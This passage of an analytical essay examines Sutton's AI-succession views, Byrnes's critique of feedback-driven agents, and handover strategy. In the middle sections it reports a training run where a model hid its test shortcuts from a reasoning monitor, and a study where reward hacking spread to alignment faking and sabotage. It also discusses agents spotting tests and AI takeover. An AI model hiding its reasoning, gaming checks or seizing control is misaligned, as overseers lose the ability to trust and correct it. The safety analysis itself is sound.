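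Another commenter thought that honest feedback early in training would deal with most of Byrnes's examples. An agent still too weak to force anyone to press a button would learn that threatening people earns a penalty, and its values would already have formed by the time it was strong. Byrnes replied that a chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad can still discover later that sacrificing the queen sometimes wins the game. People also discover new ways to trigger their own rewards. Nobody watching humans 100,000 years ago would have predicted ice cream, video games or fentanyl, yet each triggers the brain's old rewards very effectively. His examples show that an agent good at exploring can overturn an early lesson, but not that it always will. His own case of the person who refuses to try a drug suggests that some early values lead an agent to avoid experiences that would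 change them.

One reader suggested that a researcher sympathetic to Silver might concede that the paper's sketch is not sufficient, but argue that alignment is a normal engineering problem and that people will be able to work on it by trial and error before AI is capable of destroying anything important. Byrnes objected that nobody knows whether the problem can be solved until somebody solves it, and that if there is no solution, a research programme like Silver and Sutton's can only end in what he calls a recipe for summoning demons.

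Others would let untrustworthy agents do useful work under guard. A commenter pointed out that operators can repeatedly reset an AI's memory to stop it from gradually learning how to get past their defences. This may be a good precaution for a chatbot, but if an agent's whole value lies in what it has learned over the years, a reset would destroy what its owner paid for. The owner would therefore be under constant pressure not to reset it.

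Designers could also make agents more short-sighted. An agent rewarded only for its user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to plot against anybody. Byrnes agrees that this might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton present as a main benefit of their agents. He notes that some of Silver's DeepMind colleagues have studied a method called MONA, which limits an agent's ability to pursue long plans that people don't understand. They consider such plans dangerous, while Silver and Sutton look forward to them as discoveries. Byrnes thinks both groups are right, because the ability to make such plans makes an agent both useful and dangerous.

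Byrnes's own hope comes from the human brain. Some people are both very capable and kind, so at least one set of built-in rewards can sometimes produce that combination. He suspects that human social rewards are unusual in that they depend on what a person is thinking, not only on what she does or what happens to her. Such a reward might penalise an agent's plan to deceive somebody before the agent acted on it. But nobody knows how this works in the brain, and Byrnes said he had no plan of his own.

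He doesn't seem to have become more optimistic since. In December 2025 he called for a new research field on designing reward functions. A February 2026 post, apparently also by him, is titled "Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

Byrnes has shown that Silver and Sutton's plan, as written, doesn't meet their aim of reliable steering. The weak point is the upper level, where they don't explain what keeps the user's feedback truthful once the agent can influence it. Byrnes also claims that a powerful agent built this way would almost certainly be willing to kill people. He can't demonstrate this, because it depends on how well such an agent would explore and plan, and nobody has built one. But Silver and Sutton are proposing to build these agents, so it is reasonable to expect them to explain why the agents would be safe.

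### Google's accidental penalty

Google ran into a small version of the feedback problem by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means passing the test without properly doing the task, which is a form of specification gaming. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details.

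During the run, features of the model's answers that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common, while its use of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only its reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because Google measured the two things separately. Google also compared the run with a similar one in which whatever assigned the penalty could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general,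 probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run was small and used a model that Google never meant to release, and nothing suggests that the model set out to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning makes penalized behavior less common. Here the model was penalized for mentioning the shortcut as well as for taking it, so it could avoid part of the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. A user puts similar pressure on his fitness coach if he complains only about the cheating he notices.

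### How far the evidence carries over

Google's result comes from a language model, and Sutton's agents would be very different. The mechanism carries over best, because it depends on reward and not on text. Any agent that learns from penalties, and can avoid them by hiding something, has an incentive to hide it. The percentages do not carry over, because they reflect one model, one set of tasks and one badly aimed penalty.

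In one respect the problem could be worse for experiential agents. Google could measure the concealment because its model reasons in English, which let researchers compare what it wrote with what it did. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. Their overseers might then have no written reasoning to read, and would have to judge the agents by behaviour alone or find a way to interpret their internal workings.

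Other results from language models may carry over less well. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the code for their own paper. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in tests that resembled chats.

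This fits Byrnes's expectation that reinforcement learning can wear away the decency a model gets from human text. But the spread from cheating to sabotage may also depend on that text. Human writing is full of characters who are dishonest in several ways at once, so a model that learns to cheat like them may pick up their other dishonest behavior too. An agent that wasn't trained on human text would have no such characters to imitate. It might game its step counter for years without any ill will, and still be dangerous if somebody tried to take the counter away.

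Researchers are starting to measure these training pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a method for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The goal is to replace some of the qualitative argument about how traits spread with numbers. Researchers could in principle try a similar analysis on a small experiential agent, with a simulated user whose complaints the agent can learn to prevent, long before anyone builds an agent that could do real harm.

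## What other reinforcement-learning pioneers and their companies say

Silver and Sutton wrote their plan together, but they have said very different things about the dangers of AI. Researchers who agree on how an agent should learn may disagree about whether AI should succeed humanity, so their own statements are better evidence of their beliefs than their shared methods.

### Schmidhuber and the crown of creation

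Jürgen Schmidhuber has expressed the view closest to Sutton's. He is best known for his work on neural networks, but he has also worked on reinforcement learning since about 1990. His laboratories in Munich and Switzerland developed the long short-term memory network, which Google adopted for speech recognition on Android phones.

In June 2017, Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a keynote at the AI for Good summit. TelecomTV's *The AI civilization will expand into space* (2017) reports that he expected AI to match human intelligence within a few decades and surpass it very soon afterwards. "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear," he said. He compared the change to the origin of life and thought people could find beauty in being part of it. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, from the same year, he said he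 had been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him. He doubted that staying at the summit of creation was desirable.

Schmidhuber expects succession and welcomes it, and he gave much the same cosmic reason for it six years before Sutton's succession talk in Shanghai. His remark that the universe "wants to become intelligent" is open to the same objection as Sutton's appeal to the universe's point of view, because a universe doesn't want anything. Sutton allows that the successors may include enhanced humans, but Schmidhuber goes further and expects an AI civilisation that sets its own goals and spreads across the galaxy in a way humans cannot follow.

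He told Deutsche Telekom that nobody has any reason to worry, partly because AIs will not be very interested in people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, and that superintelligent AIs will likewise be interested in each other. People are cleverer than ants but do not set out to kill them, and he says that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. (More recent estimates put the ants at about a fifth of the weight of the humans.) He also expects AIs to look for resources in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth.

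Indifference is not much protection, though. A builder with nothing against ants will still pour concrete over a nest. Ants as a whole survive because quadrillions of them live almost everywhere, but that doesn't protect the ones in the nest. AIs would also start out on Earth and need its mines, factories and power stations before they could use anything in space, so they would compete with people most directly at the beginning.

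### Barto, Silver and Carmack

Andrew Barto, who founded the field with Sutton, is more worried about AI than Sutton is. When they received the Turing Award in March 2025, Barto told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is bad engineering practice. He compared it to building a bridge and testing it by having people use it. The Associated Press reported at the time that Sutton thought fears that AI threatens humanity were overblown, and that Barto disagreed because people have to consider unexpected consequences.

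Barto's warning is about careless release, so someone could agree with it and still welcome succession. But the warning is hard to reconcile with Sutton's wish for permissionless innovation, since engineering projects such as public bridges need permission before they open.

Barto also shows that a researcher can work on some of the same ideas as Sutton without coming to share his confidence about where AI is heading. In 2004 Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez published a method for agents that reward themselves for learning new skills, using the options framework that Sutton had helped to invent. Their simulated agent learned to operate the objects in a playroom, which resembles the play that Sutton considers central to intelligence.

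In May 2023, Silver signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023). Hundreds of people signed it, and Geoffrey Hinton was listed first.

By signing the statement, Silver publicly agreed that extinction should be prevented, and so rejected the bleakest version of succession. His signature does not show what he thinks of the milder versions, in which people survive but AIs hold most of the power. Signing also committed him to very little. The statement does not mention regulation, although Fortune described the signatories as calling for urgent regulation. Sam Altman signed it while running OpenAI, and Silver later founded a company to build superintelligence.

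John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, worked with Sutton for almost three years at Keen Technologies, which Carmack had founded. In 2022 Carmack told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he did not expect a "fast takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming power in days or weeks. He pointed out that such a system would need a lot of specialised hardware with fast connections, so it could not simply escape onto ordinary computers across the internet.

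That forecast puts Carmack nearer to Sutton than to Byrnes on how alarmed people should be, but it is only about speed and doesn't rule out a slow takeover. His decision to work with Sutton shows that he valued Sutton's research, though it would be unfair to infer that he wants machines to take over from humans.

### Silver's company

Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing programs, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, a European record for a company's first large funding round, as CFi.CN's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026) reports. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the systems the company plans to build "superlearners".

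In September the company announced six new cofounders. Constantin points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026) that "cofounder" is a generous title for them. Four came from DeepMind, where their projects included AlphaStar, a program that beat professional players at the strategy game *StarCraft II*. According to CFi.CN's summary, the six will lead work such as reinforcement-learning research, computing infrastructure, engineering strategy and fundraising. The summary does not mention a head of safety, but a short news item about new staff is weak evidence of how a company handles safety.

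Silver can want both to prevent extinction and to build superintelligence without contradiction if he believes he can build it safely. The Era of Experience paper describes one approach he might take. If he does, Byrnes's objections to the paper would apply to a well-funded company.

Silver's company has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power, and *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. An AI that needs a large data centre would be easier for outsiders to find and switch off than the 20-watt agent Sutton wants.

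The two companies may also disagree about simulation, which DeepMind's game-playing programs relied on. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that training an AI on synthetic data, which people generate by computer, is "just a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. A simulated drone, for instance, will not reproduce exactly how a real drone's motors wear out. Javed accepted that agents should learn from simulators, but only if they build them themselves and correct them from experience.

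This is a reasonable argument about learning, but a simulator built by people has an advantage for safety. Testers can put an agent in situations where it could cheat or do serious damage and see what it does without anyone getting hurt. An agent that learned only in the real world would make its first dangerous mistakes there. Such tests would expose a clumsy agent's misbehaviour, though a capable agent might recognise that it was being tested.

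### Keen, Oak Lab and Openmind

Keen Technologies also aims to build general intelligence through reinforcement learning. At Amii's annual conference in May 2025, Carmack showed a system that learned to play Atari games using a camera to view the screen and a real joystick to control the game. It had to handle delays and imperfect equipment, which do not arise in a pure simulation.

Sutton and Javed left Keen in July 2026 on apparently friendly terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton praised Carmack and said he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Sutton wrote that Keen and Oak Lab both believe in reinforcement learning, but that Oak Lab considers current deep-learning methods weak and inefficient. His stated reasons for leaving were scientific and give no sign of a quarrel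 about succession.

Oak Lab is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, calls the 20-watt agent the lab's "holy grail". In his July 2026 interview with Jin, Sutton said he hopes to save energy with a brain-like machine that would do many calculations in parallel and leave the data where it is. An ordinary computer stores its data in one place and does its calculations in another, and it uses a lot of power moving the data back and forth.

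The company had barely started when Sutton and Javed spoke to Sequoia Capital in August. They planned to start with a handful of people who already understood their ideas and to grow slowly. They described no safety plan, and their only comment on what success would mean for humanity was Sutton's short answer that people would not become irrelevant.

Nichols reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, which could make its agents harder to inspect. Many other reinforcement-learning programs keep a record of their experience and train on it repeatedly. Sutton has good reasons for avoiding this, since storage takes memory and energy, and people do not learn by replaying perfect recordings of their lives. But if an agent developed a dangerous habit after a year of work, investigators would have no record of the experience that produced it unless someone had kept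 a separate one.

Sutton also works with the Openmind Research Institute, the non-profit he announced in 2023 to carry out the Alberta Plan. He told Jin that Openmind and Oak Lab have the same purpose, which is to understand how intelligence works and share that understanding with the world. The company exists because advanced research is expensive and investors can help pay for it.

Sutton's involvement in both organisations is an obvious weakness of the arrangement, because he will sometimes have to choose between publishing an idea through Openmind and selling it through Oak Lab. OpenAI, which faced a similar choice, began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research, added a profit-making arm in 2019, and by 2023 was withholding most of the technical details of its best model. Sutton's investors will expect a return, though he may resist that pressure better than OpenAI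 did.

### Whether openness lowers the risk of misuse

Sutton gave Jin two reasons for sharing knowledge openly. He thinks that a technology's benefits grow as knowledge of it spreads, and that greater transparency about the latest research reduces the risk of misuse. The second reason is surprising because publishing an idea also gives it to people who want to misuse it.

It can still be right. Cryptographers publish their ciphers so that other experts can look for weaknesses, and they generally distrust a cipher that only its makers have tested. If many people understood how experiential agents worked, more could recognise a dangerous one and build defences against it.

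Whether this outweighs the danger depends on how much publication helps each side. The expected number of successful misuses is:

n × p

Here n is the number of people who try, and p is each one's chance of success. Suppose ten people would try if the knowledge were secret, each with a 20 percent chance, so two would succeed on average. If publication raises the number of attempts to 30 but improves defences enough to cut p to 5 percent, the average drops to 1.5. If p falls only to 10 percent, the average rises to three. These invented figures illustrate why openness works well for ciphers, where defenders can repair a weakness quickly, but could work badly for engineered diseases, where a vaccine takes months.

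AI might resemble either case, depending on what people publish. A paper explaining why neural networks forget is widely useful and poses little danger. A finished agent that anybody could copy and retrain would be much riskier, because its makers could never recall it. Sutton's argument also covers only misuse by people. Openness would help against an agent with harmful aims of its own only if somebody used the published knowledge to learn how to control it.

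Sutton does not favour complete openness. He told Jin that some core technical information needs short-term protection through patents, though no technical secret can last for ever. This is confusing, because a patent application normally has to explain the invention publicly, and a patent lasts 20 years. One filed in 2026 would expire in 2046, six years after the date he cited for general intelligence. The published interview is in Chinese, so he may have used the English word "proprietary" and meant that Oak Lab would keep some ideas to itself for a while.

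His openness fits both his dislike of central authority and his view of succession. The more people know how to build such agents, the harder it becomes for any government to stop them, so sharing the knowledge makes his forecast more likely to come true. But scientists valued open publication long before anyone discussed AI succession, and Sutton would probably want to publish his work even if he thought humans would always be in charge.

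### The robot kindergarten

Openmind and the Chinese company 他山科技 (Tashan Technology) have a joint project in Beijing to create an experimental space for robots. The project gives a more concrete idea of how Sutton thinks people and machines might live together. Sutton told Jin that most robots are built to follow fixed instructions and soon break if they have to learn by trial and error. The partners want robots tough enough to explore for months instead of days, much as small children spend years learning to walk and pick things up.

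Sutton would also like agents to enjoy learning. A baby gets bored with a toy when there is nothing more to learn from it. He proposes that an agent should measure its own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward. He supported the idea with a saying of Confucius about the pleasure of learning and practising. Schmidhuber published a similar proposal for curiosity and boredom in 1991.

Such a reward could make a robot learn quickly, but it would not make the robot care about anyone. Sutton said robots would have an important role in caring for old people. Much of that work is repetitive, and a robot rewarded only for learning might lose interest in an old man once it could predict everything he was going to say. To keep it with him, its designers would have to reward it for his comfort as well. They would then face the problem Byrnes raises, that a robot can value the signs of comfort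 without valuing the man.

Sutton's hope that the mature robots will serve human society may be compatible with succession, even though heirs do not usually work for the people they replace. Parents hope that their children will be useful to society and still expect them to take it over one day. If Sutton means service in this sense, as when a doctor serves patients without being subordinate to them, the kindergarten fits the idea of AIs as offspring quite well. The robots could then serve for decades before they or their descendants became more powerful than people.

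The comparison fails once the children grow up. A doctor chose her profession, gets paid, and can resign. A mature robot would presumably belong to a company or a nursing home, and if it could not refuse the work, it would be in the position Sutton calls slavery. If it could refuse, nobody could promise that it would serve. He would have to give up either the assurance that robots would serve or his objection to controlling powerful AIs, at least once the robots had minds that deserved respect.

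Adults in a kindergarten also shape what children want. Whoever runs this one will decide which behaviour to reward, and so will influence the robots' goals much more than Sutton's complaints about imposing human goals suggest. That may be the most reassuring thing about it, because his practical work lets people teach machines how to behave, though he has not explained how they would make the lessons last.

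### How often succession comes up

Statements by a few well-known researchers do not show how common such arguments are, but *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence from a larger group. It examines what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about the risks and effects of AI in 491 episodes broadcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The counts here come from the September 2026 revision of the study, which was first released in December 2025.

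They used language models for most of the work. Two models separately summarised each guest's remarks and broke the arguments into conclusions and premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models then labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, and grouped arguments that relied on the same causes. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 concerned existential risk. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

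The researchers themselves sorted the groups under five questions, one of which is whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. It covers 36 of the 216 lines of argument in their catalogue on existential risk. Many of the 36 are about something else, such as AI saving people from nuclear war or disease. The following 20 bear most directly on succession:

| Argument | Label | Lines of argument | Speakers |
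|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| AI carries life from Earth into space, even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Futures with people, machines or hybrids are not inherently threatening | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |
| Machines can survive over cosmic time and humans cannot | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |
| Competition favours AIs that displace humans | Pessimistic | 2 | 1 |
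| AI continues life's struggle against entropy | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |
| Future artificial beings will value the distant future more than people do | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |

These make up about 9 percent of the catalogue, so succession was a minority subject even in conversations about existential risk. The speakers who raised it were fairly evenly divided, with 11 pessimistic lines of argument and nine optimistic ones. The closest thing in the catalogue to the consolation a successionist might offer is probably a view the researchers list under a different question. One speaker thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because AI would let the universe go on doing something interesting.

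The two sides share some predictions, and they disagree more about how to feel about them than about whether they will come true. Both start from the idea that machines can hibernate and repair themselves while human bodies are fragile. One group hopes this means something of humanity will reach the stars, while the other concludes that the future does not belong to people.

This differs from what Koçak and colleagues found about existential risk in general. On average, 40 percent of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, and only 11 percent about values. New evidence could in principle settle many disputes about causes and forecasts. It would do less to settle a dispute between Sutton and Hinton, because both expect AI to take over, but Hinton hopes he is wrong and Sutton thinks people should celebrate.

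The counts are small, and they come from guests whom one podcaster chose to invite. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the arguments were later grouped, and the figures in the table depend on that grouping. Schmidhuber, Silver and Carmack have all appeared on the podcast. Three speakers argue that AIs will lose interest in humans and turn to each other, which closely resembles Schmidhuber's view. Two speakers make an argument close to Carmack's point about hardware. But the catalogue counts speakers without naming them, so it cannot show whether reinforcement-learning researchers are more inclined to accept succession than anyone else.

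## Strategic objections to accepting succession

Someone could agree with Sutton that a good successor would be better than human rule and still want people to stay in charge for now, because once people hand over control, they can get it back only if the AIs agree. Until anyone can tell a good successor from a bad one, keeping the option to hand over control later is valuable even to a person who expects to use it.

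### The value of waiting

Let a good successor be worth 1 and a bad one 0, and suppose that a successor built now has a 0.3 chance of being good. Accepting it is then worth 0.3. If waiting costs 1 percent of the future's value but raises the chance to 0.6, waiting is worth:

0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594

That is nearly twice as much. One percent is also a generous allowance for delay. If the successor's civilisation would last a million years, all equally valuable, one percent would be 10,000 years.

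A fairly modest test could raise the chance that far. Suppose it passes 80 percent of good successors and 20 percent of bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, 24 of the 30 good ones would pass, and so would 14 of the 70 bad ones, so 63 percent of those that passed would be good. People would need between two and three attempts on average to find a candidate that passed, but even if each attempt took off another 1 percent, the result would be about 0.615. Most of the improvement would disappear if bad candidates learned to pass. If half of them passed, only 41 percent of the candidates that passed would be good. An agent that hides its aims, as Byrnes fears, would be trying to pass.

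In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues for waiting. He accepts that some future humanity may want to hand over power, but thinks people could first become much wiser, especially collectively. He sees a decision reached after such reflection as very different from "handover to moloch", a nickname for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody chose. He also warns against assuming that whatever happens by default will be good just because some form of succession might be desirable.

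Handover may not always be permanent. According to *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, AIs might return decisions to people after achieving some limited aim, because they could not make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability, or even because they knew they were misaligned and were honest enough to act on it. The post recommends that people keep their own decision-making institutions in case this happens.

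That seems sensible, but the AIs people most wanted to remove would probably be the least willing to go. Suppose a fifth of bad successors gave power back, and people then waited for a better one. Accepting a successor now would be worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.594, or about 0.38, still well below the 0.594 from waiting.

The point of no return may also come before anyone formally gives up power. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* cites Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between trusting AIs that could betray people and letting AIs make the decisions. A country whose AIs ran its army and power stations would already be trusting them in this way, even if its parliament still passed every law. Anyone who wants to keep the choice open would need to watch for that earlier stage.

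### What could make waiting a mistake

Sutton could reply that delay would require the central control he opposes, since a company that waits alone lets another go first. People would also have reason to seize an authority that could hold back AI everywhere. This is worrying partly because, as *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues, people vary enormously in how moral they are, and those who would seize power for themselves are likely to be among the worst.

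The delay could go wrong in other ways too. A war or pandemic might destroy civilisation while people waited, or the careful developers might stop while the careless ones carried on. The table applies these possibilities to the example, in which accepting a successor now is worth 0.3:

| What happens during the delay | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| The chance of a good successor rises to 0.6, as hoped | 0.594 |
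| The same, with a 0.5 percent yearly risk of another catastrophe for 50 years | 0.46 |
| The same, with a one-in-four risk of a permanent and worthless dictatorship | 0.45 |
| The chance of a good successor stays at 0.3 | 0.297 |
| The same as hoped, with a 2 percent yearly risk of another catastrophe for 50 years | 0.22 |
| The chance of a good successor falls to 0.2 | 0.198 |

A delay that achieves nothing loses very little. If a delay could not make matters worse, a 1 percent chance of doubling the odds of a good outcome would be almost enough to justify it. Delay is dangerous when it makes a bad successor more likely or leaves the world exposed to some other disaster for a long time. So the case for waiting depends heavily on who waits and what they do in the meantime.

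Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a "plan C", favoured by the blogger Scott Alexander, for gaining time without a central authority. Careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they could, work on making it safer, and release it only when less careful companies were about to overtake them. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for power, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys speed up. The plan also gains time only while the lead lasts, and rivals who knew about it would have a reason to speed up too.

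It may also be hard to build superintelligence and stay in control of it while deciding whether to hand over power. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in charge through monitoring and by keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. Barak's plan would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, people who wanted to wait would have to do without superintelligence in the meantime, and without any medicines it might have invented.

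Much of the harm from waiting would fall on people alive now. More than 60 million people die every year, and a good superintelligence might save many of them. In the example, waiting doubles the chance of a good successor, so someone who cared only about living under one should prefer to wait if she had a better than even chance of surviving the delay. A healthy 30-year-old would accept a 20-year delay on those terms, but an 85-year-old might not. Both would also have to consider the ordinary years of life a bad successor could take from them.

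This is a serious reply to anyone who asks the sick to wait for the sake of the distant future. But Sutton is not well placed to make it, because a few decades hardly matter from the point of view of the universe.

### Handing over on purpose

Alexander's 2026 essay "Against Against Handover" defends a position that sounds like Sutton's but adds a condition that Sutton leaves out. The essay describes several ways AI might govern, and Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the fifth, which he calls "God". In the passage she quotes, he imagines that people have built a godlike AI and determined to their own satisfaction that it is fully aligned. He would then let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

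In Alexander's version, people choose to give up power after checking who will receive it, whereas Sutton forecasts that power will go to the most intelligent whether or not anybody has checked. Supporters of Alexander's kind of handover therefore have good reason to resist Sutton's, since people would have no power left to hand over if an unexamined AI took it first. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause. Alexander objects mainly to people who insist that worried employees should quit their AI companies and raise the alarm.

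Teslo doubts that anyone could tell whether an AI was benevolent enough. Alexander's condition could also do harm if people treated it as a formality, because a company in a race would be easily satisfied. His phrase "to our own satisfaction" doesn't specify whose satisfaction counts, and the company's staff might well disagree with the rest of humanity.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further and rejects handover even to a godlike, benevolent superintelligence. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to be aligned with. Any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to refuse it. His argument is strongest against giving one AI unlimited, permanent authority, and it matters less for narrower arrangements, such as letting an AI allocate hospital beds under rules that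 voters can change. If he is right, no test could justify Alexander's handover, and that kind of successor could not reach the 0.6 in the example.

### How a forecast could help itself come true

Predictions of succession might be self-fulfilling, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money. If people believe that nobody can prevent succession, they have little reason to try, and so never build a defence that might have worked.

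Park and Tegmark built a mathematical model of this. A movement to restrict AI to uses that help people instead of replacing them consists of m groups, and a movement for unchecked deployment consists of n groups. They fight a series of battles. The first movement wins the whole conflict if it gets n battles ahead and loses if it falls m battles behind. Dividing a movement into more groups makes each one weaker. If the second movement has s times the total strength of the first, then in the basic version the first movement's chance of winning the conflict is:

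q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), where x = sm/n

When x is exactly 1, the chance is m / (m + n).

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always a movement's best choice against a sufficiently strong opponent. For example, a completely united movement has a 50 percent chance of beating an opponent that is five times stronger and consists of ten groups. If the movement splits into two groups, its chance falls to 17 percent, and if it splits into three, to about 1 percent.

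However, uniting requires each member to make a sacrifice now, while victory brings benefits only later. Suppose that those benefits, after allowing for the wait, are worth ten times the sacrifice to each member. Uniting two groups raises the chance of winning by 33 percentage points, which is worth 3.3 times the sacrifice, so a well-informed member will make it.

If one member wrongly believes the opponent is 20 times stronger, she calculates that even a united movement would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning. To her, uniting is worth about 0.005 times the sacrifice it requires, so she refuses. In the model any member can veto the agreement, so her false belief keeps the movement divided and its real chance of winning at 17 percent instead of 50.

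Park and Tegmark call this defeatism and cite Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable as an example. They also quote him and Google's Larry Page to illustrate collaborationism, the belief that one would benefit from the other side's victory. A collaborationist would refuse to help even if helping required no sacrifice. Someone who accepted all of Sutton's 2023 talk would have both reasons for not helping.

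Complacency has a similar effect, because people who are sure that everything will be fine won't mount a defence either. Park and Tegmark's example is a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The model therefore implies that people should be told accurately how strong the other side is, even when the news is bad.

The veto is a weakness in the model because real campaigns go ahead without people who decline to join. The categories are also broad. Park and Tegmark list as defeatist Dario Amodei's remark that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it. That remark could discourage people from trying to stop AI, but it could also be true. Park and Tegmark accept that quotations do not prove anyone meant to divide the opposition.

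Park and Tegmark offer thin evidence that such talk changes what people do. They cite an artist who wrote in December 2022 that AI art was probably not something people could change, and that it was hard to know how to feel. Image generators improved greatly within about a year, and Park and Tegmark think artists who waited probably missed opportunities to resist. Their corporate examples show that campaigns can divide opponents. The packaging industry helped create a group whose anti-litter advertisements blamed careless individuals rather than the companies making the packaging. But the campaign did not tell people that litter was inevitable.

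In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Teslo describes a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who build AI. She says some want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. If enough of them feel this way, an agreement to slow down might have more support inside the companies than people realise. However, her evidence is anecdotal, and people may find it easier to wish for a rule they do not expect.

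Kulveit's account of why successionist ideas spread applies especially to people who build AI. Most of them know the arguments about risk and also want to think of themselves as good. Calling succession inevitable eases this conflict by putting them on the winning side of history. Kulveit quotes an essay, "The future of AI is already written", which claims that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it.

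This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Other beliefs would relieve the same strain, such as the belief that good people should build advanced AI first, and Kulveit says successionism is one of the less common results.

### Losing control by giving up

People can lose control even if the AI in these arguments does nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Because this definition concerns whether people get what they want rather than whether they can command a machine, a group can lose control by failing to come together and choose a goal, or by giving up after its first failure.

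On this definition, if humanity stopped trying to influence succession, it would already have lost some control, long before any machine was able to take it. But Sutton could reply that if nobody can prevent succession, preventing it is not an attainable goal, so people lose no control by dropping it. They would lose control only if they also dropped goals they could achieve, such as delaying succession or influencing what the successors value.

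Chin and colleagues also separate control into levels. A person can lose control of something minor and keep control of what matters most to her. They conclude, too, that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. These points give less support than they might seem to for Sutton's advice to concentrate on one's own life and family, because those smaller goals depend on the bigger ones.

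### Sutton's likely answer

Sutton's interview with Patel suggests a reply to these critics, though he has not given them this reply himself. He said in the interview that he was just trying to be "realistic about where we are" and to ask how people should feel about it. He would probably say that predicting succession does not make someone responsible for it, and that someone who believes it is coming should not hide this to keep other people's spirits up. He would add that people should still try to make the future good and keep change voluntary. He might also warn that campaigns to unite humanity behind one future would cause the conflict he wants to avoid, since people want different futures.

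It would be wrong to ask Sutton to deny what he believes, and a campaign that relied on false hope would suffer when people found out. But the first of his four premises concerns what people will agree to do, which depends partly on what they think others will do. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast that coordination will fail can therefore affect whether it does, especially when it comes from someone as respected as Sutton.

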